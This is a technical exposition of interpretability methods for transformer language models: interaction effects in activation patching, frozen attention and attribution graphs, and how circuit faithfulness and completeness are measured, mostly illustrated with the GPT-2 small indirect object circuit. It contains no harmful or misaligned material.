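For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean sentence and one with three unrelated names. The table gives the average effects on the logit difference for some heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. All 144 heads are ranked from most helpful (1) to most harmful (144).

| Head | Group | PIE (restoring) | INT | NIE (ablating) | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
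| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
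| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 resembles a component of the max network. Restoring it in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but ablating it in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. Ablating head 9.6 even improves the answer, so the rest of the network more than makes up for its loss.

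The S-Inhibition, Induction, Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads are closer to the components of the min network. Head 8.6 is the most important head by ablation and among the last by restoration. The four types of head help the Name Mover Heads attend to the right name, and their signals are little use in a sentence that doesn't repeat a name. The three-name sentence also usually contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so a Name Mover Head usually has no "Mary" to copy, and steering its attention can then hardly raise that name's logit.

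If a researcher built a circuit from the top 26 heads in the ablation ranking, it would leave out 7 of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads: the Name Mover Head 9.6, four of the eight backups and both Negative Name Mover Heads. The four backups that behave most like Name Mover Heads all rank lower by ablation than by restoration, but three of them stay in the top 26. Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of sign, would bring back the Negative Name Mover Heads but not a backup like 9.0.

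The restoration ranking would miss 12 of the circuit's heads: 8 of the 9 Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads, head 8.6, one Backup Name Mover Head and both Negative Name Mover Heads. So although switching from noising to denoising removes the interaction from the score, it makes the ranking worse at recovering this circuit.

Choosing more similar prompts isn't a solution either, because low interaction can mean that the comparison hides part of the mechanism. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the rankings nearly agree, but the ablation ranking leaves all four Induction Heads, including 5.5, out of the top 26. Swapping the names throughout a sentence doesn't change where the repeated name appears, so the heads that carry its position probably produce much the same output on both prompts, and replacing one output with the other changes little.

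### Interactions between heads

INT describes how one head interacts with everything else. To find out which heads interact with each other, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate them together in the clean run. For two heads or groups of heads, A and B, the cross-interaction is

xINT(A, B) = (effect of ablating both) − (effect of ablating A) − (effect of ablating B).

It measures how much larger the effect of ablating A becomes once B is ablated. In the max network, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, because A matters only after B is ablated. In the min network, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because A stops mattering once B is ablated. These signs are the opposite of those for INT, which is easy to overlook when comparing the two.

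The most striking result comes from dividing GPT-2 small's heads into the 26 in the circuit and the 118 outside it:

| Ablated heads | Fall in the logit difference |
| --- | --- |
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This was true of 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few odd prompts don't explain it. When the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads support the right name, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is already ablated, they support the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. The cross-interaction is the first effect minus the second, or −2.52.

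Mixing values from the two sentences may explain this. When all the heads are held at their three-name values, little in the network distinguishes "Mary" from "John". If the intact model's logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, a fall of 3.68 leaves it near zero. Ablating only the circuit combines head values computed from different sets of names, and a fall of 4.75 from the same starting point leaves a clear preference for "John". Li and Janson would call this spoofing, and 4.75 would then overstate how much the model depends on the circuit's information.

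Pairs of heads are easier to interpret. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition Head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token Head have a negative cross-interaction, meaning that each head matters less once the other is removed, as in the min network. We would expect this if the S-Inhibition Heads pass on what the earlier heads supply. The strongest of these interactions, −0.503, is between heads 8.6 and 5.5.

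The cross-interaction has the opposite sign for overlapping components. In the greater-than task, ablating MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. This exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 0.216, the cross-interaction, so each layer partly compensates when the other is ablated. Hanna and colleagues had described the early MLPs as mostly a chain, in which each depends on the ones before it. A pure chain would give negative cross-interactions.

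A positive cross-interaction can mean that two components compensate for each other, or that a component that harms the task depends on the other. For example, ablating head 8.6 reduces the harm done by Negative Name Mover Head 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62. Head 10.7 depends on 8.6, but the cross-interaction is positive because the effect of 10.7 becomes less negative. To interpret the sign, we have to know whether each head helps or harms the task.

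### Whether to report the interaction or remove it

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that interaction can describe a real mechanism, though many statisticians treat it as a nuisance that blurs the line between direct and indirect effects. Acid reflux inflames the esophagus, and inflammation can lead to cancer. If the reflux stops, the inflammation heals, so in their simplified example it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues, and the whole effect is interaction. Radiation that damages the ovaries or testes causes infertility even after the exposure has ended, which is a pure indirect effect. A doctor would want to know which kind of damage a patient has, and an analysis that removed the interaction couldn't show this.

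Vaidyanathan and colleagues make the same argument about neural networks. A large positive INT indicates that a head works only in combination with something else in the clean run, while a large negative INT indicates that its contribution shrinks there, perhaps because other heads do the same job. In either case, a ranking from one kind of run may mislead. Given the clean and corrupted runs, measuring INT takes only two more runs per head for each pair of prompts, one for noising and one for denoising.

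This is a good reason to report both effects, but INT gives little information about which other components are involved. Using it to find the heads that take over from the Name Mover Heads would pick out mostly the wrong ones. The backups 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 hardly matter more when the Name Mover Heads are ablated, even though their negative INTs might suggest that they duplicate those heads. Their cross-interactions with that group are at most 0.02 in size. Head 10.2 has a smaller INT, −0.07, but its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 under the same ablation. Head 11.2 has an INT of almost zero, but it switches from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

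Testing groups directly avoids this but soon becomes impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. A full account of the 26 circuit heads would need a separate interaction for each of the roughly 67 million sets of two or more heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that INT can at best narrow this search.

An average INT can also hide differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the restoration effect across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean, so an average INT near zero could combine strong interactions of opposite signs. INT also depends on the scale of the outcome, because effects that add in logits can interact in probabilities. Reports of interaction should include the scale, the corrupted prompts, and a measure of the spread between prompts.

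The values were also easier to interpret here than they will usually be, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check the signs against the roles that Wang and colleagues had already assigned to the heads. In a network where each head does a little of several jobs, INT would mix several relationships into one number, and researchers would have no independent list of roles to check it against.

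## Freezing attention patterns and normalization to draw attribution graphs

Most of the experiments so far froze whole components, but a researcher can also freeze part of a component's computation and let the rest react. This works well for attention heads, because a head's pattern (which positions it attends to) is separate from its values (the information it moves). If we reuse a head's attention pattern from the clean run, its output still responds to changes in the values, but only as a weighted sum with fixed weights.

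### One head with its pattern frozen

Suppose a head at the end of a prompt can attend to two earlier tokens. An earlier component, E, writes to the first token, which adds ln 3 to the head's attention score for that token and 4 to the value the head copies from it. Without E, both tokens have a score of 0, the first has a value of 4, and the second has a value of 0.

In the clean run the scores are ln 3 and 0, so the softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The first token's value is 8, and the head outputs 0.75 × 8 = 6. The effect of zeroing E depends on what can react:

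| What reacts | Weight on first token | Value of first token | Output | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| values only (pattern frozen) | 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| pattern only (values frozen) | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| both | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The first two falls add up to 5, but the fall with everything free is 4. The head multiplies the value by the attention weight, so losing part of the value has a smaller effect once the head attends less to that token.

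With the pattern frozen, halving E's output lowers the head's output by 1.5, exactly half the effect of removing E. With the pattern free, it lowers the head's output by 2.2, which is more than half of the 4 lost by removing E. The effect with the pattern free also depends on the second token's value. If that value were 12 instead of 0, removing E would lower the output by only 1, because the head would shift its attention to the second token. With the pattern frozen, the output would still fall by 3.

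Freezing the pattern therefore makes effects scale proportionally and add up, but it also makes a component that changes only the attention score appear to have no effect.

Normalization is the other nonlinear step around a head. Freezing its scale turns it into division by a constant and removes the self-repair that comes from rescaling. In a transformer without MLPs, freezing the attention patterns and normalization scales makes the network linear for a given prompt.

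### Measuring paths of different lengths

Elhage and colleagues used frozen patterns in 2021 to study a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. They wanted to know how much the model relied on chains of two heads, in which a second-layer head moves what a first-layer head has already moved. No single activation holds the contribution of these chains, so they could not simply overwrite it. Instead they ran the model several times:

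1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss.
4. Repeat the third step to include longer chains.

In the second run, only the token embeddings reach the logits. In the third, each head adds what it computed from the embeddings alone, so the loss reflects paths through one head. The fourth run adds paths through two heads, so it includes every path in this model. The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal contribution of the paths added.

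The chains of two heads reduced the loss only slightly, so Elhage and colleagues focused on single heads, mainly those in the second layer. But the result covers only what heads pass to each other through values. The same model has induction heads, which rely on a first-layer head to put information about the previous token into their keys. Every run reused attention patterns that had been computed with this information, so the experiment could not detect the most important interaction between heads in the model. Elhage and colleagues note that it did not measure interactions through queries and keys.

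### From a linear network to a graph

Ordinary transformers also have MLPs, which remain nonlinear when the attention patterns and scales are frozen. Freezing the MLPs' outputs would remove this nonlinearity, but it would also stop any effect from passing through them. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used transcoders instead and pointed out that the connections between their features are then exactly linear for a given input.

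Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this approach at Anthropic. Their transcoders are cross-layer, so each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature is active only if its input, the pre-activation, exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token.

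Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder changes the model too much. On a set of prompts that the 18-layer model completed correctly but without great confidence, the replacement model chose the same next token only 50% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy of the model for each prompt they want to explain. They add a constant to each reconstructed MLP output to make up for what the transcoder missed, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run.

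On that prompt, the copy's activations and logits match the original's exactly. The way the copy is built guarantees this, so the match is not evidence that the copy reaches the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere.

An *attribution graph* is a graph of this copy. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the output logits and the constants that correct the transcoder, which they call error nodes. The edge from a feature s to a feature t is

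A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the paths from s to t that run through frozen heads and the residual stream without passing through another feature. For example, suppose a feature on the token "Sally" has an activation of 2 and only one head carries it to the last token, with an attention weight of 0.75. If a full-strength copy would add 1.2 to the target's pre-activation per unit of activation, then w is 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9 and the edge is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

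An edge is the direct effect of zeroing a feature, meaning the effect that doesn't pass through other nodes in the graph, with attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen. Attention heads are not nodes, so a path through a head counts as direct. Influence that passes through other features appears as a path with several edges. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backward through the graph stops at any error node. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware, with the request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the model's refusal.

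Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. Removing about nine in ten nodes typically reduces the behavior that the graph explains by 20%. In Haiku's pruned graph for "36+59=", some paths compute the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95.

### Testing the graph in the original model

The graph describes the copy, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model. In the addition example, they set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their original values. The estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from the same reasoning.

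A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so adding its changed output at every layer during a run could count the same effect twice. The model's response to the change at layer 2 might already include part of what the researcher adds at layer 3. *Constrained patching* avoids this. The researcher chooses a range of layers, computes in advance what each MLP in the range would output if only the chosen feature changed, and fixes the MLPs at these outputs. The original model then runs onward from the end of the range, so only MLPs after the range can respond to the change. Attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

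Unlike constrained patching, iterative patching also recomputes the features inside the range. This captures their reactions to the patch, but the transcoder's errors accumulate from layer to layer.

Constrained patching tests a single edge only weakly, because it holds fixed nearly everything that the graph holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct edges are therefore "nearly forced to be confirmed". A more informative experiment changes feature A, which has an edge to B, and checks whether B's response then affects C as the graph predicts.

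In one test of the agreement, they ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph, including indirect paths, was 0.72. The graph is therefore fairly good at predicting which features will respond strongly, but because both quantities ignore sign, this result doesn't show that it predicts the direction of the response.

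Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the copy and the original in the same way and compared the resulting changes in their internal states. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. They matched much less well in later layers, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators cause this, since the original model's normalization still reacts to a perturbation.

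The case studies are weaker evidence than these measurements. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative values, instead of zero, to change the output noticeably. The results are better evidence for the broad outline of a mechanism than for the size of any edge.

All of these experiments also froze the attention patterns in the original model, so the correlation of 0.72 applies to a model that cannot redirect its attention. Agreement with the original model when its attention is not frozen is probably lower on prompts where a perturbation would change what the heads attend to, but these tests cannot measure how much lower.

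### Tracing why a head attended where it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". These edges are correct but not very useful, because they don't explain why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting question. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show what made the model attend to option B.

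Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Before the softmax, a head's score is the product of a query and a key, each of which is a linear function of the residual stream at its position. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢᵀ W gⱼ,

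where the fᵢ are the features at the position doing the attending, the gⱼ are the features at the position it attends to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Further terms cover biases and whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Each term is the amount by which one pair raises or lowers the score.

Kamath and colleagues also had to find out which heads carried each edge. Two transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with that distance. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into features, on the residual stream at every layer, and drew edges only between neighboring layers so that each edge passes through only one layer of heads. This method explains attention but loses some of the linearity that motivated the original graphs. It has no transcoders to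 replace the MLPs, so its edges through MLPs are gradient estimates that may hold only near the original activations.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found that some heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier copied onto the "Sally" token the information that it follows "Aunt". When the researchers removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from only the first group's keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

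They had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to achieve this. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect a version of the Hydra effect, in which a later head starts attending to a token because an earlier head has stopped. The number of heads that seem necessary therefore depends on whether the other heads' patterns are frozen.

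The original graphs also miss why Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, but "No" when the question has "red" instead. In both cases, features on "banana" activate the features that lead to the answer, and the small differences between the two sets of banana features don't account for the change in answer. Different heads carry the information in the two cases. One group attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another when they clash. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

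A token's score alone does not determine its attention weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all the tokens. In the two-token example, raising the second token's score from 0 to ln 3 reduces the first token's weight from 0.75 to 0.5, even though the first token's score stays the same. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which of the other tokens matter.

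### Checking learned interventions by freezing attention

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, used frozen attention for a different purpose. Distributed alignment search is a popular method for finding which direction in the residual stream represents a concept. It trains a direction so that patching the state along only that direction produces the output expected for another input. Oddly, patching along the learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small models, where a site is one layer at one place in the sentence.

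One reason is that patching along a learned direction can increase a head's attention to a token even when patching the whole state would not. Let Δ be the difference between the states on the two inputs, and let a be the gradient of the head's attention score with respect to the state. To first order, patching the whole state changes the score by a·Δ, while patching along a unit direction d changes it by (a·d)(d·Δ).

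Suppose Δ = (4, 0) and a = (0, 2). Then a·Δ = 0, so patching the whole state leaves the head's attention unchanged. Only the second coordinate of the state affects the score, and it is the same for both inputs. But patching along d = (1, 1)/√2 moves the state by (2, 2), which changes the second coordinate and raises the score by 4. A head that gave this token 2% of its attention would now give it 53%.

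To measure how much of each effect depends on such shifts, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each patch with all later attention patterns frozen at their values from the unpatched run. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on two short sentiment templates. An effect of 1 equals the effect of switching the entire input. The whole-state column shows either the effect of patching the site alone or the effect that patching it adds to a patch elsewhere in the same layer, whichever was larger on the training data.

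| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 (second template) | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| final state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

Summed over all sites, freezing attention preserved 90% of the effect of whole-state patching but only 61% of the effect of the learned directions. It removed 58% of the amount by which the learned directions' effect exceeded that of whole-state patching. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz call the learned direction's effects at these sites off-route, and freezing attention removed 75% of them.

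They recommend repeating any learned intervention with attention frozen. This check is useful and takes little compute, but it can't establish on its own whether an effect is an artifact. The S-Inhibition Heads work by redirecting attention, so freezing attention would remove most of their effect even if it were genuine. No attention layer follows the final state, so freezing doesn't change the learned direction's inflated effect there. Comparing the effect with that of whole-state patching reveals the excess, and freezing shows whether the excess passes through changes in attention.

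The 0.90 is mildly reassuring for attribution graphs too, because it suggests that frozen attention patterns preserve most of the effect of natural changes in a state. But it is a sum over many sites, and many of the tasks are grammatical ones in which the two inputs differ by a word or two. Such small differences may affect the information that heads move more than which positions they attend to. On a prompt like "Aunt Sally", freezing the patterns could remove much more of the effect.

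### When contribution and causal effect differ

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, freeze even more of the network. They observe that heads and MLPs both compute a weighted sum of vectors. In a head, the weights are the attention pattern and the vectors are the tokens' values. In an MLP, the weights are the neurons' activations and the vectors are the neurons' output vectors. Their method, UNPACK, holds these weights and the normalization scale at their values from a single clean run, so it needs no transcoder and no second prompt.

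UNPACK starts with each component's direct logit attribution, divides that credit among the earlier components that supplied its input, and repeats the division back to the token embeddings. At an attention head, it assigns a third of the credit each to whatever formed the queries, keys and values, an equal split that is set by convention rather than measured. Because queries and keys receive a share, credit can reach the components that determined where the head attended, which the original attribution graphs leave out.

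The result is each component's contribution to the computation that took place. To test whether these contributions predict the effects of ablation, Chen and colleagues scored how strongly components in the Pythia models feed later attention layers and later MLPs. They then subtracted a component's output from the input of one type of layer and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the score and this decline averaged 0.72 to 0.96, depending on the type of layer and the model's size (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters).

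The method also recovered links in the indirect object circuit. When it traced back from the Name Mover Heads, it typically ranked an S-Inhibition Head first among the heads feeding their queries but only tenth among those feeding their keys. This matches what Wang and colleagues found by path patching.

These rankings left out layer 0, and some of the results get worse when it is included. Components in layer 0 receive a lot of credit on every prompt, even those that don't involve the task. Chen and colleagues reran the method on sentences with three different names and counted how often each component still appeared among the inputs to the same links. Circuit heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often. The strongest components outside the circuit appeared at most 19 points less often, and the frequency of layer 0 components hardly changed.

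Chen and colleagues conclude that layer 0 acts like a bias term, a constant that the network adds on every prompt. Such a constant, like the 10 in the head that wrote 9 or 11, counts as a large contribution, but replacing the output with one from a matched prompt leaves the constant in place, so it has no effect. The knockouts in the Pythia models could not reveal this difference because subtracting a component's entire output removes the constant along with any signal.

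The explanation doesn't fit every component in layer 0. Two of the Duplicate Token Heads, 0.1 and 0.10, are in that layer, yet Chen and colleagues' counts for the circuit heads there also hardly changed. The count records only whether a component appears among the inputs, so it would stay the same for a head that writes on every prompt but writes something different when a name occurs twice. A steady count is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role in the task.

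## Testing a circuit by ablating everything outside it

Scoring heads individually doesn't show whether a chosen set of them can do the task together. To test this, a researcher can leave the proposed circuit running and ablate everything else. If the circuit is enough for the task, the output should hardly change.

Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads this way. They treated each head at each token position as a separate component, so the circuit contains only 1.1% of these components. They replaced the outputs of the rest with averages over the three-name sentences, computed separately for each template to preserve the grammar. The circuit's heads and all the MLP layers then recomputed their outputs from the modified inputs, so the test covers the 26 heads together with every MLP.

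### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C escapes ablation, F(M) the full model's logit difference, and C \ K the circuit without a set of components K. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

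The network with Y = max(A, B), where A and B are both 1 in the clean run, shows why faithfulness is not enough. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, because the output is still 1 after we remove B. But it is incomplete, because if we remove A from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit outputs 0 while the network still outputs 1. The same network shows why the definition of minimality needs the set K. Removing A from the circuit {A, B} changes nothing while B is present, but once we remove K = {B}, removing A changes the output from 1 to 0.

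For the indirect object circuit, the faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score of 3.56. The often-quoted figure that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance comes from this result.

Completeness is harder to check, because there are too many subsets to try them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the gaps were small. They then built subsets greedily, at each step drawing ten heads at random and adding the one that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. One of the subsets contained heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, a mixture of Name Mover, Induction and Previous Token Heads that nobody has explained. Completeness requires the gap to be small for every subset, so the circuit fails the criterion.

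All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but some only barely. Removing S-Inhibition Head 8.10 after the other three S-Inhibition Heads lowers the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For backup head 9.0, the largest reported change is a drop from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the model's logit difference. Removing Name Mover Head 9.6 after the other two Name Mover Heads *raises* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Head 9.6 passes even though it hurts the circuit's performance here, because the formula uses the absolute value of the change.

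### When omissions cancel

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out all the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. Removing the two Negative Name Mover Heads from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, and removing backups generally lowers it, so the two omissions may partly offset each other. Tests using random subsets and whole groups of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

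Those tests can miss components whose effects cancel. Suppose Y = A + B + D, with A = 3, B = 2 and D = −2. The circuit {A} outputs 3, as the full network does. It is also complete by the definition above, because K may contain only components of the circuit, and removing A leaves an output of 0 in both the circuit and the full network. It is minimal too. But ablating B or D alone in the full network changes the output by 2.

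A commenter on the post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* suspects that this happens in practice. If a search can zero or mean-ablate many nodes in a very large graph, it can choose to ablate important nodes whose effects cancel, and so get almost any result with very few nodes left. The commenter suggests ablating stochastically instead. In the example, ablating a random subset of the nodes outside the circuit would sometimes remove B without D, and the output would then fall to 1.

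Later papers often use "completeness" for something simpler. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the chosen measure of performance and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Completeness is the same ratio for the network with the *circuit* ablated, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This amounts to Wang and colleagues' comparison for the single subset K = C. On the effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, the indirect object circuit would score about −0.29, because ablating it does more damage than ablating every head.

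### Four ways to run the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths, which replacement to use, whether to separate token positions, whether to ablate or restore, and whether to apply this to the circuit or to everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices.

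The last two choices give four tests:

| Run | Intervention | Expected result for a good circuit | Tests whether the circuit is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | ablate the circuit | performance collapses | necessary |
| Corrupted | restore the circuit | performance returns | sufficient |
| Clean | ablate everything else | performance survives | sufficient |
| Corrupted | restore everything else | performance stays poor | necessary |

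The two tests of sufficiency can give different results. Suppose component D reads the input, E reads D and writes the answer, and the proposed circuit is {E}. Restoring E's clean output in the corrupted run brings back the right answer, because that output already contains D's contribution. If we instead ablate D in the clean run, E computes its output from D's corrupted value, and the answer is wrong. Restoring a circuit's outputs can therefore make it look sufficient even though its early stages are missing. Miller and colleagues point out that the restored components also send clean information along connections outside the circuit.

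### How far the score moves

Wang and colleagues described the indirect object circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating the heads outside it. This leaves every connection between two circuit heads intact, including some that aren't in the circuit, such as those from the Previous Token Heads to the Name Mover Heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the average score rose from 87% to nearly 150%. The circuit as described therefore favors the right name far more strongly than GPT-2 small does.

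Other changes to the test also moved the score:

| Original choice | Alternative | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| averages over three-name sentences | values from single three-name sentences | falls |
| the circuit's own token positions | every position | falls |
| averages over a few sentences | averages over more sentences | rises |
| ratio of average logit differences | average of each prompt's ratio | rises |

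The number of prompts used to compute the averages has a surprisingly large effect. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% only by averaging over about four prompts. They think an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model toward particular wrong answers.

The order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.25, or 89%. The average of the ratios is (75% + 200%)/2, or 137.5%. Miller and colleagues call the second calculation more natural, but it gives enormous weight to prompts on which the model hardly prefers either name. The first is steadier, though it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Neither average shows that the score sometimes exceeded 10,000% on individual prompts, or that few prompts came close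 to 100%.

Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One, in a four-layer model without MLPs, fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions. When its discoverers ablated the heads outside it, the circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. They had specified the token positions at which each connection operates but ignored them in this test. When Miller and colleagues took the positions into account, the score dropped sharply, which suggests that the circuit had been relying on computation at other positions.

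The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With resampling, its accuracy was 0%, lower than the 33% expected from guessing. The replacement values always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they steered the model toward a wrong answer. The circuit's discoverers wanted only to find where the model recalls the fact, so this result doesn't refute them. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with every type of replacement Miller and colleagues used.

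### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't by itself determine which circuit is best, because "the ablation partly determines the task." Their clearest evidence comes from a small Tracr model that computes, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit has to include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can leave it out under resampling, which replaces that information with an identical copy.

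A mismatch between types of ablation misled Conmy and colleagues. They tested three search methods that used resampling, but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. All three methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit that resampling requires, and adapted two of the methods to ablate connections instead of components. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

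Commenting on the online post about *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, one reader argued that a clear enough question has a correct ablation. For example, someone asking what it takes to reproduce a behavior from scratch should replace activations with zeros. The authors agreed and said they had meant this. They also conceded that their advice to use mean ablation to find the circuit that picks the right name was imprecise, because it didn't specify which texts to average over.

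The choice of ablation seems to be a non-arbitrary part of what a researcher claims about a circuit, just as the variable set is part of a claim about direct causes. If so, two circuits found with different ablations can both be correct, and comparing their connections one by one is of little use in judging which search worked better.

### Searching when components depend on each other

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits with a greedy method called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, resampling one connection at a time. If the output distribution changes by less than a threshold, that connection stays ablated for the rest of the search.

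In the max network, suppose the search tests A first. Ablating A doesn't change the output, so the search removes A. Ablating B now changes the output from 1 to 0, so the search keeps B. If the search tests B first, it keeps only A. Both circuits are faithful, but neither is complete. Scoring A and B separately in the intact network is worse, because the search then removes both.

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate G between 0 and 1 and leave the model's weights alone. They then choose the gates to minimize

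−Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G).

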